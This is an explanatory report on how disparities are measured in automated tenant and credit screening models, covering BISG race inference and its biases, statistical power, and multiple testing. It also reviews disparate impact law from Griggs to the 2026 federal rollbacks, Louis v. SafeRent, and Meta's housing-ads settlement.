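1. The analyst looks up the applicant's surname and finds what share of the people with that name belong to each racial group.
2. The analyst finds the neighborhood that contains the applicant's address and, for each racial group, the share of that group's national population who live there.
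3. For each group, the analyst multiplies the two numbers.
4. The analyst divides each product by the sum of all of them, so that the results add up to 100 percent.

As a formula:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]

Here P(*r* | *s*, *g*) is the probability that someone with surname *s* living in area *g* belongs to group *r*. P(*r* | *s*) comes from the surname table and P(*g* | *r*) from the table of areas. The sum runs over every group *r*′.

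Suppose 40 percent of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60 percent are white. The applicant's neighborhood is home to 6 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans. Multiplying each group's surname share by its neighborhood rate gives 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 2.4/(2.4 + 0.6), or 80 percent. If the neighborhood were instead home to 1 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 2 in every 100,000 white Americans, the probability would be 25 percent.

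*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) sets out two assumptions behind BISG. The first is that the census tables describe the people under study. They may not, because people move after a census, the census undercounts minority groups, and renters who apply to one company are not a cross-section of the country. The second is that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. As a counterexample, McCartan and colleagues note that Asian Americans named Gupta are more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States and have higher incomes. BISG also cannot identify people with disabilities.

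Once the analyst has the probabilities, they can calculate approval rates in two common ways. Thresholding assigns a person to a group if their probability of belonging to it passes a cut-off, such as 80 percent, and usually drops everyone else. Weighting, which the Upstart monitor used, counts each person partly in every group.

### Random errors shrink the gap

Suppose a model approves 60 percent of Group A and 50 percent of Group B, and a fifth of the people in each inferred group really belong to the other. If these errors are unrelated to the model's decisions, the approval rate is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 50, or 58 percent, for inferred Group A and 52 percent for inferred Group B, so the measured gap is 6 points instead of 10. In general, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by one minus the sum of the two groups' error shares. Because the required sample grows with the inverse square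 of the gap, detecting the 6-point gap takes about (10/6)², or 2.8, times as many people as detecting the 10-point gap.

The same thing happens in a regression. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) shows that the coefficient on inferred race is a weighted mixture of the true effects for the different groups. This pulls estimated disparities toward the majority group, even when the inference method classifies most people correctly.

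### Errors that are not random

BISG's mistakes are systematic because address affects both the guess about race and the applicant's chance of approval. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) illustrate this in *Fairness Under Unawareness* with a lender that serves two neighborhoods of 100 people each. The rich neighborhood has 70 people from Group A and 30 from Group B, and the poor neighborhood has the reverse. The lender approves everyone in the rich neighborhood and nobody in the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70 percent for Group A and 30 percent for Group B, a gap of 40 points. Thresholding labels everyone in the rich neighborhood as Group A and everyone in the poor one as Group B, so it estimates a gap of 100 points.

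Their second lender approves Group B more often than Group A in both neighborhoods, at 80 percent versus 70 percent in the rich one and 30 percent versus 20 percent in the poor one. A third lender, added here for comparison, swaps the two groups' rates in each neighborhood and so favors Group A.

| | True gap | Gap by thresholding | Gap by weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender that looks only at neighborhood | 40 | 100 | 40 |
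| Lender that favors Group B within each neighborhood | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| Lender that favors Group A within each neighborhood | 30 | 54 | 22 |

Weighting measures the gap correctly when people in the same neighborhood have the same chance of approval regardless of group. It understates the gap when the lender treats Group B applicants worse than their neighbors from other groups, which is the situation a monitor most needs to measure. If Upstart treated Black applicants this way, the failing result for them, if anything, understated the disparity.

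Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which record the applicant's real race. The public records contain no surnames, so the researchers estimated race from location alone. Thresholding overstated the disparities and weighting understated them. Lowering the cut-off from 90 to 50 percent reduced the overstatement, but only because opposing errors happened to offset each other more. At 90 percent, thresholding left out 63 percent of applicants.

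The tenant model that uses postcode would have this problem too. Half of Group B lives in postcodes with no Group A residents. If a monitor labeled everyone in those postcodes as Group B and everyone else as Group A, it would measure approval rates of 30 percent for Group B and 62 percent for Group A in a quarter's applications. That is a gap of 32 points, when the true gap is 25.

In real data, BISG has both exaggerated and shrunk disparities. Xin and colleagues review mortgage studies with each result, and their own analysis, which links North Carolina voters' self-reported race to car insurance premiums by ZIP code, also produced errors of both kinds. In small-business lending, *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* (Greenwald, Howell and colleagues, 2023) found that BISG made many mistakes about Black Americans and reduced the measured gap in approval rates by 43 percent. *Principled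 Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) puts that gap at 1.4 points with BISG and 2.3 points when an algorithm judged race from images. The 2.3 is an imperfect benchmark because judgments from images can differ from what people report about themselves.

More data will not fix these errors. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (2024) concludes that uncertainty in BISG's probabilities usually adds very little to the standard error of a disparity estimate, and that systematic bias is probably the larger problem. Predicting each person's race more accurately helps only partly. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) notes that machine-learning methods sometimes predict race better than BISG, but McCartan and colleagues point out that even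 accurate predictions can bias the disparity estimate unless they are perfect.

A newer kind of correction compares approval rates between sets of surnames with different racial makeups. Suppose a model approves 65 percent of Group A and 45 percent of Group B. Applicants fall into two equally large sets of surnames, one 70 percent Group A and the other 30 percent. The approval rates for the two sets are 59 and 51 percent. Weighting gives a gap of only 3.2 points. But between the two sets, the share of Group A differs by 40 points and the approval rate by 8, so a 100-point difference in share would correspond to a 20-point difference in approval, which is the true gap. This works if surnames have no connection with approval except through race.

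McCartan and colleagues applied this idea among people who live in the same place and tested the method on North Carolina voters, whose race is on record. The rates at which Black and white voters were registered as Democrats differed by 54.6 points. Weighting estimated the gap at 24.1 points, and the corrected method estimated it at 48.5. Fisher and colleagues, who work at the fair lending company Stratyfy, dropped the address from the calculation because it can affect approval directly. They also adjusted the starting probabilities for income. In partly simulated data based on 2023 mortgage applications in Los Angeles, their method's typical error in the Black–white adverse impact ratio was about 2 points, compared with nearly 11 for weighting with the usual probabilities. An error of 11 points could turn a ratio of 0.79 into 0.90.

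The correction reduces precision. In the surname example, the company has to detect an 8-point difference between two sets of names instead of a 20-point difference between two groups, which takes about six times as many applications. The correction also fails if the model reacts to surnames themselves, which a company can check with a paired test that changes only the surname.

### Small and overlapping groups

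At 500 applications a month, a group that makes up 1 percent of applicants would supply only 60 a year. With a year of data, the company could reliably detect only gaps of about 18 points or more. Detecting a 5-point gap would take 13 years. Combining small groups gives a larger sample, but the combined rate can hide a serious disadvantage for one of them.

Comparing one trait at a time can also miss a disparity entirely. Suppose a model approves 45 percent each of Black women and white men, and 65 percent each of Black men and white women. If the four groups are equally large, the approval rate is 55 percent for Black applicants, white applicants, men and women alike.

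A company using paired tests can create as many cases as it likes for a small group. It can also use a factorial design, which varies several traits, such as race, sex and voucher use, in every combination. Every test case then contributes to the estimate for each trait. However, detecting a 5-point difference between the racial gap for women and the racial gap for men takes four times as many cases as detecting a 5-point racial gap overall.

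### Many comparisons at once

A company that compares several racial groups, both sexes and families with children in a few cities soon has 20 comparisons. If the model is fair in all of them and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5 percent level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Repeating the tests over time raises that chance. Overlapping comparisons, such as one for Black applicants and another for Black women, share data, which lowers it somewhat.

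With the Bonferroni correction, the company tests each of the 20 comparisons at the 0.25 percent level, so it misses more disparities. A sample that gave 80 percent power for one comparison gives 41 percent power after the correction, and the company needs 1.9 times as many cases to get back to 80 percent.

Benjamini and Hochberg proposed a milder rule in 1995, which limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The analyst ranks the results from smallest to largest p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. With 20 comparisons, the limit is 0.0025 for the smallest p-value, 0.0050 for the second, 0.0075 for the third and so on. The analyst flags the last result in the ranking that meets its limit and every result before it. If the smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.030, and the rest exceed 0.05, this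 rule flags four groups, while Bonferroni flags one. The milder rule suits a monitor whose alarms lead only to a closer look, because an extra investigation does less harm than a missed disparity.

### Identifying one discriminating firm

A fair housing group that receives a complaint needs to know about one landlord, so the market average is little help. Six pairs are enough to establish discrimination if the landlord always answers the white tester and never the Black tester. Detecting a 20-point gap in response rates, when the landlord answers only one tester in 30 percent of pairs, takes about 57 pairs. That is 114 similar inquiries, which most landlords would notice.

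Kline and Walters (2021), in *Reasonable Doubt*, studied how well a regulator could detect discrimination by individual employers from a handful of applications to each. They reanalyzed experiments that had sent fictitious résumés with distinctively Black or white names to real job openings. In the main experiment, each opening received four applications. An employer choosing two applicants at random from a pool of two white and two Black applicants would choose both white applicants one time in six, so this result alone is weak evidence that an employer discriminates.

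Kline and Walters's method also uses the results from the whole experiment to judge each opening. A suspicious pattern at one opening is more likely to reflect discrimination if many employers discriminate, and must be chance if none do. Most employers in the data discriminated very little, but a few discriminated heavily. The researchers estimated that at least 85 percent of the employers that called back both white applicants and neither Black applicant were discriminating. A simpler model with only two types of employer gave 62 percent, so the strength of the evidence against an employer depends a good deal on the model's assumptions.

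They then simulated a regulator who investigates an employer only when the probability of discrimination is at least 80 percent. With two pairs of applications per opening, the regulator finds almost no discriminators. With five pairs, the regulator finds about 7.5 percent of them and wrongly investigates fewer than 0.2 percent of the other employers. The simulation assumes that employers discriminate at 17 percent of openings, so among 1,000 openings the regulator would catch about 13 of 170 discriminators and wrongly investigate one or two employers. Sending strong Black applications and weak white ones raises the share caught to nearly 10 percent.

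More than nine in ten employers who discriminate still go undetected, even though the model assumes that their bias multiplies white applicants' odds of a callback by more than 50. One reason is that many employers call back very few applicants. In the fitted model, white applicants would have less than a 1% chance of a callback at half of the openings, and a test cannot reveal a preference when neither applicant gets a callback.

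An ordinary significance test does worse, because at the 1 percent level with two pairs it would lead to more investigations, but most would be of innocent employers. The researchers also doubted that their method would work with hundreds of applications to one opening, since that many would overwhelm the employer.

Large companies offer a way around this because they advertise many jobs. In one experiment, researchers sent over 83,000 applications to 11,000 openings at more than 100 companies, or roughly 800 per company (Becker Friedman Institute, *A Discrimination Report Card*, 2024). Using a false discovery rate of 5 percent, Kline, Rose and Walters (2021), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, so about one of the 23 may not have discriminated. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted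 for nearly half of the callbacks that Black applicants lost. A fair housing group could run the same kind of test on a landlord who owns hundreds of buildings. It would learn about the company as a whole, but might not be able to tell which leasing office was responsible.

### Why a quiet monitor is weak evidence of fairness

A test with little power usually finds no disparity, whether or not the model is fair. If the property company's model approves 65 percent of Group A and 60 percent of Group B, a test on one quarter's decisions will detect the gap only 22 percent of the time. The test will therefore come back negative 78 percent of the time with the gap and 95 percent of the time without it. If the company initially thought a gap of this size was as likely as no gap, a negative result should lower its estimate of the chance of a gap only from 50 percent to 0.78/(0.78 + 0.95), or 45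 percent. A negative result from a test with 80 percent power would have lowered it to 17 percent.

Problems that look minor separately can together leave a monitor with little chance of detecting a disparity. A company with 1,530 decisions per group has 80 percent power to detect a drop from 60 to 55 percent. If a fifth of each inferred group is mislabeled at random, power falls to 39 percent. If the company also applies the Bonferroni correction for 20 comparisons, power falls to 9 percent.

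The range of gaps that fit the data is more informative than a passing result. If the property company measures a gap of 2 points in one quarter, the 95 percent range runs from about 6 points in Group B's favor to 10 points against it, so the result does not prove the model is fair. To have an 80 percent chance that the whole range falls within 5 points of zero, the company would need about 2,000 decisions per group, even if the model approves both groups at the same rate.

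## What courts and regulators accept as proof of discrimination

A monitor can show that a disparity exists and roughly how large it is, but a court needs more to find a violation. In a disparate treatment case, the dispute is about why someone was treated worse. In a disparate impact case, it is about the rule that produced the disparity and the reasons for that rule, and the plaintiff does not have to prove a motive.

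### The three steps of a disparate impact case

The disparate impact doctrine began in employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a North Carolina power company that required a high school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black workers far more often than white workers, and the company could not show that they predicted who would do the jobs well.

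For housing, HUD set out the burdens of proof in a 2013 regulation. It replaced that rule in 2020 with one that demanded more of plaintiffs, but a federal court in Massachusetts blocked the new rule before it took effect. HUD reinstated the 2013 version in 2023. The test has three steps:

1. The plaintiff has to prove that a particular practice causes a discriminatory effect, or predictably will.
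2. The defendant then has to prove that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest. Speculation about possible benefits is not enough.
3. The plaintiff can still win by proving that another practice would serve that interest with a smaller discriminatory effect.

Suppose a renter sues the property company in the first drift example, where the model approves 65 percent of Group A and now 50 percent of Group B. At the first step, the renter identifies the practice of refusing most weak files and shows the 15-point gap, which is about 3.5 standard deviations from zero in one quarter's decisions. At the second step, the company produces payment records showing that 95 percent of tenants with strong files pay on time, against 80 percent of those with weak files. At the third step, the renter's expert might show that a model using past rent payments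 instead of medical debt picks tenants who pay just as reliably and approves 58 percent of Group B. The expert would need the company's records to build that model, so the renter's case depends heavily on what the judge orders the company to hand over. Some lenders search for such alternatives before anyone sues because of this third step.

*Jones v. City of Boston*, a challenge to the police department's use of hair samples to test officers for drugs, went through all three steps. In 2014 the federal appeals court for New England accepted that the test had a disparate impact on Black officers. In 2016 it agreed that the goal of a drug-free police force justified the test, but held that a jury could still find for the officers. The jury could conclude that the city had the option of following up each positive hair sample with a series of random urine tests, which might have cleared officers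 whose hair had picked up drugs from their surroundings.

### Linking the gap to a policy

The leading housing case is *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). A Dallas nonprofit sued the state agency that awards tax credits to developers of affordable housing. The agency had approved credits for 49.7 percent of proposed apartments in areas where fewer than a tenth of residents were white, and for 37.4 percent in areas where at least nine-tenths were. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. It also held that a statistical gap is not enough by itself. The plaintiff has to point to a policy that causes the gap, which the Court called a "robust causality requirement." The nonprofit lost in the trial court in 2016 because it had objected to the agency's use of discretion in general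 and had not identified a specific policy behind the gap.

A screening model makes the challenged practice easier to identify in one respect, because the same software scores everyone. But it is harder to say whether the practice is the whole model, the cut-off or one variable. The employment statute lets a plaintiff treat a decision process as a single practice if its parts cannot be separated for analysis. The Fair Housing Act has no such provision, so a defendant could argue that the plaintiff must identify the variable responsible. That may be impossible if the model combines hundreds of variables.

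Appeals courts also disagree about when a policy causes a racial disparity. In *Reyes v. Waples Mobile Home Park* (2018), a Virginia landlord required every adult tenant to prove lawful immigration status. The Fourth Circuit found sufficient causation because the rule was ten times as likely to exclude Latinos as other people. A year later, in *Inclusive Communities Project v. Lincoln Property*, the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit against Dallas-area landlords who refused housing vouchers, although most voucher holders there were Black. The court reasoned that the landlords had not caused the racial makeup of voucher holders, and that the complaint included no facts about how the racial makeup of their tenants had changed after they adopted the policy.

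The drift example would be a hard case under these rulings. A renter could argue, as in *Reyes*, that the rule against weak files excludes Group B more often. The company could answer, as in *Lincoln*, that the rule has not changed since launch and that layoffs explain why the gap grew. The renter's argument seems better, because without the rule nobody in Group B would lose an apartment for having a weak file. Either way, a record of the launch ratio and the date of every model change would be useful evidence.

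A fair overall result does not excuse a discriminatory step in the process. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54 percent of Black candidates for promotion passed a written test, compared with 80 percent of white candidates. The state then promoted a larger share of its Black candidates than of its white ones, but the Supreme Court held that this did not defeat the claims of Black candidates who had failed the test. By the same reasoning, equal approval rates for the whole building would not be a defense for the landlord whose model kept families off the upper floors.

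### How large a gap has to be

The best-known statistical convention in discrimination cases comes from *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about grand juries in Hidalgo County, Texas. Mexican Americans made up 79.1 percent of the county's population but only 339 of the 870 people summoned over 11 years. A random draw would have summoned about 688, with a standard deviation of 12, so the actual number was about 29 standard deviations lower. The Supreme Court said in a footnote that, with samples this large, a social scientist would doubt that a selection was random if the difference exceeded "two or three standard deviations." Two standard deviations is close to the usual 5 percent significance level, and chance alone produces a difference of more than three only about 0.3 percent of the time.

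The Court used the same calculation three months later in *Hazelwood School District v. United States*. The district, in the suburbs of St. Louis, had hired 405 teachers in two years, and 15 were Black. In the whole St. Louis area, 15.4 percent of teachers were Black, so the expected number was about 62, and the shortfall was more than six standard deviations. With the city of St. Louis excluded, 5.7 percent of teachers were Black, so the expected number was about 23, and the shortfall was under two standard deviations. The Court sent the case back for the lower court to decide which area was the right labor market.

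Both cases were about deliberate discrimination, and courts later applied the convention to disparate impact. A company monitoring a model must also choose a comparison group. It usually has data only on its own applicants, which can miss people the rule discouraged from applying. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the Court let a woman use national figures to challenge Alabama's height and weight minimums for prison guards. The figures showed that the minimums would exclude 41 percent of women and less than 1 percent of men.

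The four-fifths rule comes from guidelines that four federal agencies adopted for employers in 1978, which treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. According to the testing consultant Dan Biddle, the threshold dates from a panel that California's fair employment agency convened in 1971. Some members wanted 70 percent and others 90, so they settled on 80. The panel also wanted a test that field investigators could do without statistical training. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap may still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers. HUD declined to set any numerical threshold in its 2013 rule, so a ratio above or below 0.80 does not by itself determine whether a landlord has broken the law.

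The number of standard deviations indicates how hard it is to explain a gap by chance, and it grows with the number of applicants even if the gap stays the same. The ratio measures the size of the gap regardless of the number of applicants. The two measures can therefore lead to opposite conclusions, as these two hypothetical landlords show.

| | National landlord | Single building |
|---|---|---|
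| White applicants approved | 65,000 of 100,000 (65.0%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Black applicants approved | 64,400 of 100,000 (64.4%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| Standard deviations from zero | 2.8 | 1.6 |

The national landlord's gap is statistically significant, although it affects only six Black applicants in every thousand. The single building approves Black applicants at less than two-thirds of the white rate, but chance could explain the difference. If the building kept approving 65 percent of white applicants and 40 percent of Black applicants until it had 40 applicants from each group, its gap would reach 2.2 standard deviations.

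Courts disagree about whether the law requires a gap to be practically significant, meaning large enough to matter, as well as statistically significant. In *Waisome v. Port Authority* (1991), 455 of 508 white candidates for promotion to police sergeant passed a written exam, as did 50 of 64 Black candidates. The Black candidates' pass rate was 87% of the white candidates' rate, a gap of 2.68 standard deviations. The Second Circuit held that the gap was too small to prove disparate impact. If two more Black candidates had passed, it would no longer have been statistically significant.

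In the Boston drug-testing case, by contrast, the appeals court accepted a statistically significant gap as sufficient for the first step. About 1.3 percent of Black officers' tests came back positive, against 0.3 percent of white officers' tests. The ratio of passing rates was 0.99, so the city easily satisfied the four-fifths rule even though Black officers failed more than four times as often. The court refused to require practical significance, partly because nobody could define it precisely.

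Courts accept regressions as well. In *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), Black employees of North Carolina's agricultural extension service used regressions to show that they earned less than comparable white employees. The lower courts had rejected the regressions for leaving out some factors that affect pay. The Supreme Court held that leaving out a factor normally affects a regression's weight as evidence, not its admissibility. A defendant has a stronger rebuttal if it adds the missing factor and shows that the gap disappears than if it only names the factor.

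### What paired tests prove, and who can sue on them

Paired tests mainly prove disparate treatment. When matched testers get different answers, the landlord can offer an innocent explanation, such as a lease signed between the visits, and the plaintiff can try to show that the explanation is false. In disparate treatment cases, the burden of persuasion stays with the plaintiff throughout.

A test can also help a disparate impact case by showing that a policy exists, such as Harbor Group's automated refusal of vouchers. Proof of the policy's effect on a protected group has to come from other data.

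To sue in federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a fair housing tester can have standing without intending to rent. Sylvia Coleman, a Black tester, had asked about apartments at two complexes near Richmond, Virginia. The company told her on four occasions that it had none, while it told white testers about vacancies. The Fair Housing Act forbids falsely telling "any person" that a home is unavailable because of race, so Coleman had suffered the injury Congress meant to prevent, whatever her reason for asking. The white tester who also sued had received truthful answers and lacked standing on that ground. The Court also let the fair housing group that employed the testers sue, because the company's practices had impaired its counseling and referral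 service.

The Court could have narrowed this ruling in *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer* (2023), but it dismissed the case as moot, so fair housing testers kept their standing. Deborah Laufer had sued hundreds of hotels whose websites lacked information about access for disabled guests, without intending to stay at any of them. She dropped her remaining suits after a court disciplined her lawyer. Only Justice Thomas wrote that Laufer had no standing, and he distinguished *Havens* on the ground that the hotel rule does not give everyone a right to information.

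Organizations' standing to sue is less secure. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), a case brought by doctors opposed to abortion, the Court called *Havens* "an unusual case" and held that a group cannot create standing by spending money to oppose a practice. A fair housing group now needs to show that discrimination damaged a service it already provides, such as housing counseling. The cost of running tests may not be enough.

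When a company submits 2,000 pairs of invented applications to a model in a test environment, nobody loses an apartment or receives false information, so there is no plaintiff comparable to Coleman. The results can still be strong evidence in a suit by a real applicant if the same model and cut-off were used to score that applicant. A person who writes to a leasing chatbot and gets a false answer because of race is in nearly the same position as Coleman.

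### *Louis v. SafeRent*

Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for an apartment in 2021. She had a voucher that would pay most of the rent and a reference covering about 16 years of payments to a previous landlord. SafeRent gave her a score of 324, and the building required at least 443. Louis, another Black renter and a community organization sued SafeRent and a property manager in 2022. They argued that SafeRent gave Black and Hispanic voucher holders unjustifiably low scores because it relied heavily on credit history and ignored the voucher. They sued under the Fair Housing Act, Massachusetts law that directly protects voucher holders, and the state's consumer protection statute.

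In July 2023, Judge Angel Kelley let the discrimination claims against SafeRent proceed, although SafeRent argued that landlords made the decisions. Kelley ruled that the Fair Housing Act is not limited to landlords, and that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that SafeRent's score itself caused the disparity. The Justice Department and HUD had filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs' reading of the Act.

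Days earlier, a Connecticut judge had taken a different view of the same business in a case about software that flags criminal records. SafeRent was then part of the data company CoreLogic. After a trial, the judge held that CoreLogic was not liable under the Act because the landlord chose which records would disqualify an applicant and made the final decision. The plaintiffs appealed. The difference between the two systems might matter, because a landlord sets the categories in a criminal-records filter but cannot see how a score is calculated.

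The SafeRent settlement, which Judge Kelley approved in November 2024, required the company to pay $1.175 million to the renters and $1.1 million to their lawyers, a total of $2.275 million. It also bars SafeRent for five years from showing scores or recommendations to accept or decline for applicants with vouchers. A third party acceptable to the plaintiffs must validate any new score for voucher holders before SafeRent can use it. SafeRent denied wrongdoing.

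Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the score had a disparate impact, whether its use of credit history was justified, or whether a better model existed. The case is good authority that a renter can sue a screening company, but it doesn't establish how large a gap in scores has to be to show disparate impact. The five-year ban doesn't cover applicants without vouchers, whom the same kind of score may also disadvantage.

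### The law in December 2026

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to end disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible." According to *Comments To HUD on DI Proposal* (2026) by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, the first effects on housing came in September 2025. HUD told its staff to prioritize intentional discrimination and withdrew a 2016 guide that explained how to prove disparate impact after the *Inclusive Communities* decision.

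In January 2026 HUD proposed to delete the regulation containing the three-step test. In August it added a proposal to remove disparate impact from its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers programs that receive federal money, such as public housing. The Justice Department had made the same change to its Title VI rules in December 2025. The Transportation Department followed in June 2026, as Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reported, and the Education Department in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). By early December HUD had not issued a final rule on either proposal, so the three-step test is still in its regulations, although HUD has little interest in using it.

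HUD says the January proposal does not change anyone's rights or obligations, because the Supreme Court's 2015 decision stands and courts no longer have to defer to agencies' readings of a statute. HUD is right that plaintiffs could still bring disparate impact claims. But as Lehman (2026) points out in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, courts would have to work out the test without HUD's regulation. Before 2013, appeals courts differed on who had to prove the third step, and a plaintiff without access to the defendant's model could lose on that point alone.

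The CFPB has gone further than HUD. It published its final rule on April 22, 2026, with an effective date of July 21, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by GAO, Congress's watchdog agency. The old Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, stated that Congress had intended the "effects test" from *Griggs* (disparate impact) to apply to credit. The new text states that the Act does not provide for it. Under the accompanying commentary, quoted in NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a neutral criterion is unlawful only if someone designed or applied it as a proxy in order to advantage or disadvantage a group. The bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in examining lenders and bringing cases, according to the law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

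Two lawsuits ask federal courts to strike the rule down. NFHA is the lead plaintiff in a case in Washington, D.C. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the other in Boston on October 29, according to NCLC's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Until a court rules, the rule's effect depends on the type of loan. The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate impact claims over mortgages. For car loans, credit cards and personal loans like Upstart's, a plaintiff has to persuade a judge to reject the bureau's reading of the credit statute, or use state law.

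State law has therefore become more important. On September 17, 2026, fourteen attorneys general said in guidance that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable and that their offices will keep enforcing them. NFHA (2026) welcomed the guidance, which covers housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare. AFSA's *September White Paper* (2026), from a trade association of consumer lenders, reports that Illinois and New Jersey have moved to preserve or strengthen disparate impact law, while an effort in Delaware stalled. In May, Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its housing law.

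States have also applied disparate impact doctrine to models. In July 2025, the student-loan company Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million after the state's attorney general alleged that its underwriting model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the loan default rate at each applicant's college. The law firm Frost Brown Todd, in *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company*, advised lenders to keep managing disparate impact risk and to avoid abrupt policy changes.

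State agencies that enforce housing law partly with HUD's money are more exposed to HUD's policy changes. Mondaq's *State AGs Sue HUD Over Guidance Narrowing Fair Housing Enforcement* describes a suit, led by California and Illinois, alleging that HUD had barred these agencies from pursuing disparate impact claims even where state law recognizes them. Law360's *States Drop Suit Over HUD's Fair Housing Funding Changes* reports that 16 states and the District of Columbia agreed to drop what appears to be the same suit, which it describes as a challenge to HUD's funding conditions.

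Private fair housing groups, which run most enforcement tests, won a case over their funding on August 26, 2026. HUD usually awarded more than 100 grants of $75,000 to $425,000 each, but it planned to spend $46 million of the available $56 million on five grants, including $25 million for one law school. Raymond (2026), in *US judge blocks Trump overhaul of funding for fair housing groups*, reported that Judge Myong Joun blocked the plan because HUD had not given a reasoned explanation for it. HUD could therefore try again with a better explanation. NFHA, one of the plaintiffs, said in *Fair Housing Groups Nationwide Will Stay Open After Federal Court Ruling* (2026) that the groups would have had to close without the ruling.

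### The arguments over disparate impact liability

The Trump administration mainly objects that the doctrine pushes organizations to discriminate. It argues that a landlord who fears a lawsuit over unequal results has an incentive to equalize them by treating people differently by race, which the law forbids. The FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, makes this argument in a policy statement against disparate impact claims, and HUD makes it at length in its August supplement. HUD also objects to the monitoring itself, because an organization may not know about a disparity until it investigates, so the risk of liability forces it to pay for an analysis by race. HUD also considers the usual racial categories arbitrary and the lawsuits expensive.

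Under the disparate-impact test, a plaintiff has to tie a difference in outcomes to a policy, and the defendant can then justify the policy. The nonprofit in *Inclusive Communities* won at the Supreme Court and still lost its claim at the first step. Executive Order 14281 therefore describes the test poorly when it says that any difference in outcomes creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination. The complaint about the cost of litigation is more persuasive, because reaching the second step can take years and a company with a justified model might settle to avoid it.

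Justice Kennedy's majority opinion in that case insisted on causation out of concern about racial quotas. It also gave the main argument for the doctrine, which is that it can uncover unconscious or disguised prejudice. This argument is stronger for models than for people. A leasing agent who turns away Black renters has a motive that testers and witnesses can help to prove. The tenant model began to use postcode after retraining, perhaps without anyone intending it, and under the CFPB's new commentary a lender's model that did the same would probably be lawful. It might remain lawful even if the lender discovered the disparity and kept the model. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about hiring preferences for veterans, the Supreme Court held that a discriminatory purpose means acting because of the harm to a group, and that knowing about the harm is not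 enough.

Supporters also argue from the statutes. In opposing the CFPB's proposal, the Illinois Attorney General said that Congress meant the 1976 amendments to the credit statute to cover unintentional discrimination. NCLC adds that regulators and courts had read the statute this way for decades while Congress amended it several times without objecting. The bureau replied that the statute's wording matters more than that history. It expects lower compliance costs but told GAO it has no data to quantify them, and it accepts that some consumers may face greater barriers to credit.

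A company that tries to avoid disparate impact liability can expose itself to disparate treatment liability, depending on how it responds to a disparity. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because the white candidates had outscored the Black ones. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate impact suit. The Court also wrote that an employer may consider, while designing a test, how to make it fair to people of every race. A property company that finds a disparity therefore takes much less legal risk if it replaces the model for all future applicants than if it adds points to the scores of one group.

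## Platforms measured over several years: Meta's housing ads and Airbnb's bookings

Few companies publish repeated measurements of how a live system treats different groups. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, did so for its housing ads under a court-approved settlement, and Airbnb does so voluntarily for its bookings.

### The settlement

A landlord who advertises on Facebook chooses who is eligible to see the ad, and Meta's software then picks which of those people see it, partly by predicting who will respond. A landlord who targets every adult in a city can therefore reach mostly white users without asking to.

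In June 2022 the federal government sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, after HUD investigated and brought a charge. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms* (2022) describes three allegations. The first was that Meta let advertisers target housing ads by protected traits. The second was that the algorithm behind its "Special Ad Audience" tool could consider race, religion and sex when finding users who resembled a group the advertiser supplied. The third was that Meta's ad delivery software relied partly on protected traits. The department alleged both disparate treatment and disparate impact.

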